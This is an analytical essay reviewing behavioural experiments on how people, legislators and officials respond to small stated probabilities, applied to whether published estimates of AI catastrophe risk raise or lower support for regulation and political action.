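People can say in a survey that a risk matters without spending any money. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss. The chance of the loss ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss (the chance multiplied by the amount) except when the chance was 1%. At 1%, the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

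McClelland and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1% chance of losing $40, and bids split similarly. The split lasted through 50 rounds, so confusion about an unfamiliar task doesn't fully explain it. Some participants ignored the small risk and others overweighted it, so a curve fitted to their average would misdescribe both groups.

In the experiment behind *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), people were still split when the stakes were larger. Many wanted to pay nothing for insurance against very unlikely losses, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Participants given only a vague probability were less likely to refuse to pay than those given an exact one, and when they did pay, they offered more. Raising a vague probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what people would pay, and how worried they were mattered much more than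 how likely they thought the loss was.

Published estimates of AI catastrophe are closer to the vague case, because experts disagree and nobody can check who is right. A headline that "experts put the risk anywhere from 0.1% to 20%" might lose the support of fewer people than one giving a single figure of 0.1%, though the participants in these experiments were not reading about AI.

One possible explanation for bids of zero is that people don't protect themselves against losses whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) gives this as one of two possible reasons why participants in a series of laboratory studies bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The other is that each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. *High Stakes Decision Making* suggests that people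 assume a disaster "will not happen to me" and so treat its probability as zero or nearly zero.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose a different kind of threshold. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, so people may reasonably not bother. On this account, publishing a low figure could increase concern among people who had never looked it up, because it saves them the effort. Someone who had treated AI catastrophe as impossible may be surprised to hear that even sceptics give it one chance in a thousand.

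If readers of AI forecasts split in the same way, those who ignore small risks would stop supporting regulation when given a low probability, while the rest would barely change their views. Researchers should then see a cluster of people drop to the bottom of the support scale, though the average would show only a mild decline.

The comparison with insurance probably exaggerates how many people would stop supporting a regulator when the probability of catastrophe is low. Participants in an insurance experiment keep their money if they bid zero, but survey respondents save nothing by withdrawing their support. People can also easily bear a $40 loss, whereas they may have moral reasons for wanting to prevent extinction that don't apply to insurance.

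### How the time span changes the number

The same risk can fall above or below a person's threshold depending on the period it covers. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, give the example of a home with a 1% chance of flooding each year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

In six high-stakes experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people protected themselves more when they saw the probability of a loss over a longer period. The effect persisted when people made the decision repeatedly and saw whether a loss had occurred. The size of the number contributed strongly to the effect, but people were less sensitive to it when the period was longer, so they seem to take some notice of the time span.

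A 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 0.07% a year if the risk is the same every year. That assumption is doubtful, since most people who worry about AI expect the danger to depend on how capable the systems become. But the conversion shows how easily an editor could make the same estimate sound alarming or negligible.

Experience may also make people discount the risk over time. Chaudhry and colleagues note that people tend to overweight small probabilities that are described to them, but to underweight those they learn about from repeated experience. The public knows of AI catastrophe only from descriptions, but each year without one is also a kind of experience. People who heard a warning in 2023 may take the years since as a sign that it was exaggerated.

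### Comparisons that give a small number meaning

A reader who sees "0.1%" alone may not know whether that is high. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and compared it with other risks, such as dying in a car accident, to test whether people could then tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

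People needed quite a lot of context to judge how high or low a stated probability was. Kunreuther and colleagues conclude that a message has to include comparison cases whose probabilities are known, so that people can draw on their own sense of how risky those cases are. They explain this by *evaluability*, which is how easily someone can judge whether a value is high or low when seeing it by itself.

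A survey could compare a 5% chance of catastrophe to rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die, or to taking a commercial flight with a 5% chance of a fatal crash. The die helps people picture the number without suggesting whether the risk is acceptable, while the flight makes the risk seem outrageous because almost nobody would board that plane. An experiment therefore has to use the same kind of comparison in every group. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the probability or to the thought of a plane crash.

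Evaluability also creates a problem for the standard design, in which each group reads a single figure. People who see only "0.1%" and people who see only "5%" may give similar answers because neither group can judge its number. But someone who reads a news story quoting a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried researcher at 20% can see that the sceptic's figure is low. A study with one figure per group could therefore find that answers barely change with the figure, even if low figures do reassure people who see them next to higher ones. Researchers could check this by giving some participants both figures and randomly varying which one the message attributes to most experts.

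## How legislators and officials respond to risk figures

Legislators and officials seem to learn from new information much as other people do, so results from the public probably apply to them to some extent. National security officials also take probabilities into account when they judge a military operation. None of the experiments below had officials read either a low or a high probability of AI catastrophe and then judge a regulation, though such an experiment may exist.

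### Emails about AI to state legislators

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices (Schiff and Schiff 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). They randomly chose whether each office received a story about AI, expert information about it or, in the control group, only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI either as a matter of technological competition or as an ethical question.

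None of this involved a probability of catastrophe. The stories that *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives as examples are the growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to a fact sheet or story, or registered for or attended a webinar for state legislators that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 3% of control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4%. Offices responded equally well to the ethical and competitive framings. Engagement was higher in states with better-resourced legislatures and in states that had done less about AI before.

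Clicking a link shows that someone in the office noticed the message, which is only the first step of the demobilisation chain, but it doesn't show support for a bill. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and a legislator who opposes regulation might attend a webinar to prepare counterarguments.

A message can also interest legislators and still lose their votes. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) examined how state legislators responded to messages about public investment in childcare and found that stories could reduce their support for it. An email that put the risk of human extinction at 20% might get many clicks while convincing some recipients that the sender was not credible.

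A better design records what legislators think of a particular bill. Adam Zelizer did this in a Southern state legislature, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. Legislators' positions on the bills they were not briefed on serve as the comparison. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) notes that theories of lobbying and legislative committees assume that information changes legislators' support, but there was little direct evidence for this.

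Researchers could adapt the design to AI by giving legislators briefings on an AI bill that differ only in the experts' estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, either 0.1% or 20%, and recording who supports the bill.

### Numbers and words

Advisers often give officials probabilities in words, and the words can mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". *Value of Precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, reports that the officer who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

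People who prefer to express probabilities in words worry that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to take risks. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, and on members of the public recruited online. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. Participants then rated their support from 1 to 7.

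The table shows how much support changed when participants read numbers instead of words. The *p* value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if numbers and words had the same effect.

| Participants | Operation | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | All operations | −0.10 (*p* = 0.49) |
| A third or so of the same officials | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.92 (*p* = 0.03) |
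| 199 officials at Air University | Hostage rescue, middle version | −0.81 (*p* < 0.001) |
| 1,458 members of the public | All operations | −0.45 (*p* < 0.001) |

Numbers therefore didn't make people more willing to take risks. The two groups of officials agree about whether numbers made them *less* willing on the only version of the hostage rescue that the Air University officials saw, although their overall results seem to differ. Across all the operations, the War College result is compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.4 points and a rise of about 0.2.

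The fall may have occurred because people took "unlikely" to mean a lower risk than the number that replaced it. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into seven equal parts, one for each phrase, and replaced "unlikely" with 35%. But they cite earlier research in which people took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. In the hostage scenario, people who read that the raid had a 35% chance of harming civilians may therefore have pictured a more dangerous raid than people who read that harm was "unlikely". Participants who read words also saw a scale with all seven phrases in order, which may have reduced this problem. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers made people think harder about the risk or whether people dislike basing decisions on numbers.

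This caution could affect AI policy in different ways, depending on which option officials consider risky. A cautious official might reject a pause in AI development as too drastic, or might refuse to let a company release a more powerful model. Numbers also made people more willing to wait for further information. At Air University, support for delay rose from 3.14 to 4.11 out of 7. An official who wants to wait might prefer to make companies report on their models, or to pay for independent testing, before deciding on anything stricter.

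The same experiment also varied the stated chance that the hostages were at the suspected location (50%, 65% or 80%), which is closer to the question about stated probabilities of catastrophe. Officials generally opposed operations when the assessments were pessimistic and supported them when they were optimistic, so they clearly used the probabilities. But these figures lie in the middle of the scale, where a difference of 15 points is easy to grasp, and they describe a plan's chance of success rather than the risk of a catastrophe. An official might take both 0.1% and 5% to mean that a catastrophe won't happen.

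The lowest of the seven phrases, "remote", covers everything from 0% to 14%. It would apply to both the median sceptic's 0.12% in the 2023 forecasting project and the 10% that the median AI researcher gave in December 2024. An official who received only the word would not know that the two estimates differ.

Choosing probability phrases based on evidence of how people interpret them helps somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built lists this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and people understood them better than the official lists used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and by American and British intelligence bodies. A list for AI catastrophe would need several phrases for chances below 10%, though, and few people use different words for one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

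When officials have to produce estimates themselves, using numbers can make them less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who chose from the seven phrases. Their average squared error was also 14% higher. Most of this increase came from the worst performers, and among officials with above-average accuracy the difference was not significant.

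An official asked for a numerical probability of AI catastrophe may enter 0% when they mean "very unlikely". Researchers who ask officials for their prior beliefs would then record more certainty than the officials have. Brief training might help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found in a study of 1,894 national security officials that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

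### How much weight policymakers give to new evidence

In the averaging model used earlier, *w* is the weight a reader gives to a new figure. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) calculated this weight for people who work on development programmes. The 400 participants came mostly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

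Participants first assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a programme, such as free school meals, on school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether one of the results was well above or well below what the participant expected, and whether the results came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

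The weights clustered around 0 and 1, so many people either kept their estimate or switched to the new one. The average weight of 0.2 in the AI Impacts polls might conceal the same split. Only 55% of Vivalt and Coville's weights fell between 0 and 1. The other participants moved away from the evidence or overshot it, and the researchers think some of this was noise from the sliders.

Participants gave more weight to good news. Excluding the most extreme responses, the weight was about 0.17 higher when the result was better than expected. Among people whose weights fell between 0 and 1, the difference was only 0.08, and chance could explain it.

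If officials treated AI risk in the same way, low figures would move them more than high ones. For example, an official might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and give a weight of 0.2 to bad news and 0.37 to good news. Reading 19% would raise the official's estimate to 11.8%, while reading 1% would lower it to 6.7%, though both figures are 9 points from the original estimate. That would be a reason to take the demobilisation claim more seriously for officials. However, good news in this experiment meant that the kind of programme the participants work on is effective, which many of them presumably wanted to hear. It is unclear whether officials would be similarly pleased to read that AI is less dangerous than they thought.

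People who combine old and new evidence correctly give less weight to imprecise results. Participants seemed to adjust too little for precision, but this was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six new studies, the typical participant would be 95% sure that the true effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when the range should be 3.2 points wide. Officials with the same habit might treat "10%, but experts range from 0.1% to 50%" much like a plain "10%".

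The evidence changed decisions as well as beliefs. In another part of the survey, 308 participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. When the results for cash transfers were one point higher on average, participants gave them 7.1 percentage points more of the money. When the results had wide confidence intervals, participants gave cash transfers 8.4 points less and further research 5.7 points more. So people did notice uncertainty when money was involved, and like the officials who read numerical probabilities, they wanted more information.

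Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between policymakers and the other groups in either bias, but their sample included only about 84 policymakers, so they could have missed a small or moderate one. Policymakers were surer of their initial beliefs than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. They gave new evidence roughly as much weight as members of the public did in an online version of the experiment.

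Elected politicians may not differ much from the public. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compared how well legislators and the public knew what policy proposals would cost, and how much each group learned from expert research. The legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased at first, but after they saw the research, their beliefs became more accurate and more closely related to their positions. They largely resembled the public in what they knew, how they learned and how they used the information.

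This supports using results from the public as a rough guide to how legislators respond, though cost estimates are much more familiar to legislators than probabilities of extinction. They deal with budgets all the time and can often check later whether an estimate was right, which nobody can do for a 5% chance of extinction.

### What local officials think about regulating AI

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, one in spring 2022 and one in spring 2023, each with just over 500 respondents. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

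| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Think the government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Pessimism rose by 20 points and support for regulation by 18 over the same period. This is consistent with concern leading to support, but the release of ChatGPT could also have raised each separately. For example, an official might have become more pessimistic after trying the chatbot and more supportive of regulation after hearing party colleagues call for it.

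A low probability of extinction would probably not reverse the rise, because most of these officials had other reasons to worry. Between 2025 and 2050, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% threats to American democracy. Most also saw benefits in policies that do not depend on whether AI might kill everyone. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy, with 80% saying they would be beneficial, and 72% said the same of regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair.

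Republicans and Democrats had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but different views on policy, so among officials too, concern doesn't translate directly into support for regulation. The party gap on regulating AI shrank from 32 points to 16, though this may be partly because support among Democrats had less room to rise.

The partisan gap could widen again. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff (2025) notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. Schiff uses a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of legislative debates in three states to examine how partisanship develops. If AI becomes a party issue, legislators may judge a risk figure of 5% or 20% mainly by who is quoting it.

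For now, many officials may be open to persuasion. In the local surveys, 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they did. People who know little about a subject tend to give more weight to new information, as Vivalt and Coville found. But 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to look for risk figures.

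### Does p(doom) matter to policymakers at all?

Some people who follow AI policy think that p(doom) matters a lot to AI safety researchers and very little to policymakers. Others are convinced that if the US government believed AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, it would shut them down immediately. Both claims could be true, because officials might ignore the figures now because they don't believe them, but take drastic action if they came to believe them.

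Both claims usually rest on general impressions of how Washington works. Such impressions can be well informed, but people who work in policy rarely see what the same official would have done with a different risk figure. They mostly see how officials respond to the whole situation, including lobbying, party leaders and constituents, whose influence on state legislators' priorities CSMaP described in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025).

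The 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound shows how little a single case can tell us about how officials respond to probabilities. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", though according to other accounts, he concluded that it was about 50-50. He discussed explicit probabilities and ordered the raid despite the uncertainty, but nobody knows whether he would have called it off at 30%, or how much the number influenced his decision.

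Researchers could ask officials directly how high the chance of extinction would have to be before they supported a licensing law, a pause, or the seizure of data centres. The answers would be more informative than anecdotes, but they might be no more stable than the public's thresholds. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, adding a single question roughly halved those thresholds. Officials might also name a threshold that sounds responsible but behave quite differently when a real estimate crosses it.

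It would be better to assign the probability at random. Researchers could ask some officials to suppose that the intelligence agencies put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 1%, and others to suppose that the agencies put it at 25%, then ask all of them about the same measures. This would test only what officials would do if they believed the figure. A second experiment could test whether they believe real published estimates.

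Getting officials to take part is difficult but possible. More than 95% responded to the survey by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, because military colleges handed it out to their students. Vivalt and Coville got responses from 31% of eligible people at their main workshops, but from only 10% of the past participants they emailed.

The small number of officials is a harder limit on what surveys can detect. The United States has only about 7,300 state legislators, so even a survey that all of them answered would be slightly too small to reliably detect a fall in support from 70% to 67%. The smallest detectable fall would be about 6 points with the 1,894 officials in Friedman's study and about 24 points with the 129 legislators in Schiff's survey. Small effects could still matter, since 3 points in a 100-member chamber is three votes.

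The claim that a 25% risk would prompt the government to act at once is easier to test, because it predicts an enormous effect. If 30% of officials supported a pause after reading that the risk was 1%, an experiment with 200 officials in each group would usually detect a rise to 44% among those who read that it was 25%. A null result in a study of that size would be hard to reconcile with the claim that officials would act at once if they believed the number.

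## Whether changed opinions become political action

People's opinions about AI regulation can change independently of their willingness to act, for example by writing to a legislator. The last step of the demobilisation chain, from opinion to action, therefore needs its own evidence, and there isn't much. The best-known research on how numbers can demobilise people is about election forecasts. In a game played for money, people voted less often when a forecast made the result look certain, but field experiments on real turnout conflict with this finding. In a large experiment on AI and jobs, one message made people want more government intervention but less willing to sign a petition.

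### Election forecasts and turnout

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) asked in *Projecting Confidence* whether such forecasts keep people from voting.

In their first experiment, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who didn't. Participants were randomly assigned to see the favoured candidate's expected share of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. The two formats describe the same polls but sound very different. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). If polls put a candidate at 52%, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate is one standard error above a tie and has about an 84% chance of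 winning. Most people would call 52% of the vote a close race, but would see an 84% chance of winning as a safe lead.

Participants who saw only one format gave these average answers when the candidate was furthest ahead:

| What they read | Share of the vote they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| The candidate has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

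People who read the probability expected a landslide. Some of them confused the probability with the vote share, since 8.6% of those who saw only a probability gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share. Across all the races, people who saw probabilities were also more certain who would win, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of this clearly changed whether participants planned to vote. About 93% said they would, whichever format they saw, a share high enough that a ceiling effect could hide a rise but not a fall. Westwood and colleagues found signs of a slight fall after participants saw more extreme probabilities, but only after adjusting for party and past voting, and they call that result exploratory.

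Saying that one will vote costs nothing, so the second experiment charged people to vote. The 1,171 participants received $15 each and were put in one of two teams for five rounds. Voting cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, everyone saw a forecast with a vote share and a probability of winning, each picked at random by the computer.

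People voted less often as their team's probability of winning moved away from 50%. At 70% they voted 3.4 percentage points less than at even odds (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 90% they voted 6.9 points less (3.6 to 10.2). The effect didn't depend on how good people were with numbers, and in follow-up experiments it didn't depend on how many others were playing. There was also no sign that it depended on whether the team was ahead or behind.

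The vote share had no detectable effect on voting, but the game was a poor test of it because vote shares stayed within 10 points of even, while probabilities could be more than 40 points away. The estimated effects per point were similar. An extra 10 points of probability lowered voting by 1.7 points, and an extra 10 points of vote share lowered it by 1.3, with a much wider margin of error. The difference between the two measures still matters for newspapers, because real races are usually close in votes and often lopsided in probability.

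### The replies, and the evidence from real elections

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said none of the evidence supported the claims and the article shouldn't have been published. His main objection was that people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman couldn't see where Silver got this from, but in the first experiment, people who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at about 70%. The Pew Research Center, where Messing worked at the time, also pointed out that the study doesn't show voters overestimating a candidate's chance of winning.

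The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested a way to reconcile the results. People may read an 87% chance as 70% and still expect a landslide, and their decision to vote may depend on how close they think the race is. Silver replied that this requires assumptions the researchers didn't test. That is a fair criticism of the first experiment, but people in the game did vote less, whatever margin they had in mind.

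Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities make people's beliefs more extreme but found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people in four studies (*p* = 0.13). A *Projecting Confidence* co-author replied that stated intentions are weak evidence of what people will do. Urminsky also argued that the effect limits itself, because a probability hardly distorts beliefs in a very close race, where a few abstentions could change the winner, and distorts them a lot in a lopsided race, where an enormous number of people would have to stay at home to change the result. Gelman, who dislikes probability forecasts for other reasons, concluded that he didn't know whether they could swing an election.

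Experiments measuring real turnout have produced mixed results on whether telling people an election is close makes them more likely to vote. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls before the 2010 elections for governor that made the race look close or not close. People changed their beliefs about the race, but this had no effect on whether they voted, and a much larger trial in 2014 also found little relationship. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, telephoned voters in seven states and told them that a type of contest had been decided by either a smaller or a larger number of votes. Turnout was higher among those who heard the smaller number, and the call worked better than an ordinary reminder to vote.

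The difference may depend on whether people took in the message. Westwood and colleagues note that earlier trials tended to find effects when a caller delivered the poll results and none when the results came on a postcard, which many people probably threw away unread. They also cite a natural experiment involving exit polls, which leave much less doubt about the result than forecasts do. French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had come out, which lowered their turnout by 12 percentage points.

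Showing a second format alongside a probability may help people interpret a forecast. *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,934 people before the 2022 French presidential election, in which some saw a real forecast and others saw none. The probability alone raised the vote share people expected for Emmanuel Macron by about 5 points, and the projected vote share alone lowered it by nearly as much. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out, and people were better at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round. The study measured expectations, not turnout, so it doesn't settle the argument about voting.

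### A pointless vote and a small hazard

It is tempting to read these results as evidence that a low probability of AI catastrophe will keep people from acting. But an election forecast affects a different part of the decision. Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person should vote if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*

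where *P* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit if one's side wins, *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and *C* is the cost of voting. An election forecast changes *P*. It tells supporters that their candidate will win or lose without them, while the outcome matters to them as much as ever.

For someone deciding whether to write to a legislator about an AI regulator, *P* is the chance that the letter decides the outcome. *B* is the good the regulator would do, which in the earlier model is the probability of catastrophe, times the share of that probability the regulator removes, times how bad the catastrophe would be. A low stated probability reduces *B* but does not change *P*. In the paid game, *B* was the $4 difference between winning and losing for everyone, so the game did not test what people do when they learn that less is at stake.

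The two kinds of probability also have opposite effects over much of their range. Raising a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 90% gives supporters less reason to vote, because their votes are less likely to matter, while the same increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe gives people more reason to demand protection, unless they conclude that nothing will help. People who conclude that resemble the losing team in the game, so the election research is at least as relevant to the fear that high figures cause despair as to the fear that low figures cause complacency.

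A closer AI counterpart to an election forecast would be a political forecast, such as "there is a 95% chance that Congress will pass no AI law this year". A reader might remain just as alarmed about extinction but decide that writing a letter would be pointless. A low risk figure could also discourage action if readers take it to mean somebody is already dealing with the danger. For example, an expert who says 2% because they expect strict regulation is in effect predicting that the campaign for regulation will succeed, and a supporter who understands this may leave the campaigning to others.

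All of this assumes that people act because they think they might change the outcome. A single letter very rarely changes it, so duty, habit and the company of friends probably explain most political action. If so, both kinds of probability may have little effect on people who already take part.

### Petitions about AI and jobs

Battiston and colleagues measured something closer to action on AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Some participants read one of three invented statements by a politician about AI and automation, and a control group read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, and pledged to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs, and pledged to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician said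 that the future was uncertain, and pledged to do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on these issues. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, which were again optimistic, pessimistic and balanced. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how the other groups differed from the control group, in percentage points.

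| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

A researcher who had asked only about policy would have concluded that the balanced statement mobilised people. Willingness to sign a petition fell, but almost all of the fall came from the optimistic petition, which lost 3.4 points. This is not clearly demobilisation, because someone campaigning for restrictions on AI would not count those signatures as a loss.

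The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by almost 7 points but did not detectably raise willingness to sign, so little of a change in opinion may carry over into action. However, a comparison between groups of this size would usually detect only a rise of about 3.6 points or more, so up to half of the newly convinced might have been willing to sign without producing a detectable difference.

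The optimistic statement is the most relevant to the demobilisation claim. It lowered demand for intervention and reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points (*p* = 0.015). Since 17% of the control group chose that petition, it lost about one prospective signer in seven. The fall in demand for intervention came entirely from people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs beforehand, which fits the prediction that reassurance mainly affects people who are already worried. However, the fall in willingness to sign petitions of any kind came from people who initially had no clear opinion.

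This is probably the best evidence so far that a reassuring message about AI can reduce political engagement, but it did not test risk figures. The statement was about jobs, gave no probability of catastrophe, and included a full argument and a policy programme. Readers may have skipped the petition because a politician had just promised to deal with the problem. The optimistic statement also had a less consistent effect on policy views than the table suggests. When participants picked from a list of specific measures, those who had read *any* statement, including the optimistic one, were slightly more likely than the control group to choose constraints on big technology companies, though that result is borderline.

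Dropouts may also have distorted the comparison with the control group. That group had 3,304 members, while the others had between 2,650 and 2,773. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. If everyone had an equal chance of being assigned to each group, up to a fifth of some groups may have quit at that point, and those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in politics. The study is a discussion paper and has not yet been peer reviewed.

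Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or one in fourteen of those who had said yes, perhaps partly because the link appeared only at the end of the survey. Of the real signatures, 52% went to the balanced petition, 36% to the pessimistic one and 12% to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could see who clicked on the link but could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the figures in the table measure stated willingness to sign, which is only a little closer to behaviour than an opinion is.

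An experiment that measures real signatures would need a very large sample. If 3% of a control group signs and a reassuring message cuts that by one in seven, to about 2.6%, researchers need roughly 27,000 people in each group to detect the fall. A campaign organisation could manage this with its mailing list. It could send everyone the same appeal, but tell half that experts put the risk at 1% and the other half that they put it at 20%, then count the letters that reach legislators from each group. The people on such a list are unusually worried, but they are also the people whose letters the campaign would lose if a low estimate reassured them.

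### How long the effects last

Most experiments on messages about AI seem to record people's views within minutes of showing them the message. When a legislator is deciding how to vote on a bill, the people who contact them may have read such a message weeks or months earlier, and may no longer remember it.

About two months after the main survey, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants. They found no differences among the groups in demand for intervention (*p* = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy. They take this to mean that the effects had faded. Between the two surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, so people had other things to think about.

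The follow-up was much smaller than the main survey, though. If its participants were spread evenly, each group had about 750 people, and a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference only if it was about 7 points or more. The follow-up could easily have missed the pessimistic statement's effect even if it had stayed at its original 6.7 points. The gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups is more informative because it was originally 9.3 points. The follow-up would almost certainly have detected that gap if it had persisted in full, and would have had about an even chance if it had shrunk by half. So the effects probably faded, but these data can't show whether they faded completely.

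The effect of a stated probability might last longer than that of a politician's speech. Battiston and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of messages that merely bring a topic to mind wore off sooner than the effects of new information. "Experts put the risk at 5%" is information, but people forget numbers easily.

Repetition complicates things further. Suppose that reading a reassuring figure lowers support for a regulator by 3 points, and that half of whatever effect remains wears off each month. Two months after a single reading, support is down by only 0.75 points. But if the same person reads such a figure every month, the fall just after each reading approaches

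3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6 points

A one-off experiment would therefore overstate the lasting effect of one article and understate the effect of steady coverage. This example assumes that the tenth article works as well as the first, which is doubtful because people who have already accepted a figure learn nothing new from seeing it again.

### Support that nobody votes on

Issue importance is how much weight people give an issue when they decide how to vote or spend their time. Legislators have little reason to act on majority support for AI regulation if hardly anyone bases their vote on the issue.

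A low stated probability of catastrophe could make AI matter less to voters without reducing their support for regulating it. Suppose 70% of voters favour a regulator and one in ten of those supporters would switch parties over it, which is 7% of the electorate. After a year of headlines with low figures, support is still 70%, but only one in twenty supporters would switch, which is 3.5% of the electorate. A survey of policy support would show no effect, even though the share of voters who would switch had halved. In the ranking exercise by Coleman and colleagues, extinction came sixth out of eight issues, which suggests that importance could be low even where agreement is high.

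Battiston and colleagues found that, at the time of their survey, AI and automation were largely missing from party platforms and parties' social media in Europe and the United States. They think politicians said little about the technology partly because it was unclear who would win and lose from it, and partly because voters who heard arguments about AI moved towards moderate positions, which gives parties little to disagree about.

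In their follow-up, about 40% of respondents said they had read at least one article or blog post on AI or automation, and 25% said they had looked up a political leader's position. Half said they had become politically active on the topic or would in future, but for most of them this meant talking to family, friends and colleagues. These conversations may matter in the long run, but legislators don't hear them. Researchers studying risk figures should therefore ask people to rank AI against other issues, or ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked over AI.

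### September 2026 outside the laboratory

Evan Hubinger posted his p(doom) of more than 10% on X on 9 September 2026, in reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation. NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026) reproduces the post. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, citing the BBC, reports that people viewed the post more than 10 million times. Few such estimates can have reached so many people so quickly, so polls might show how it affected public opinion.

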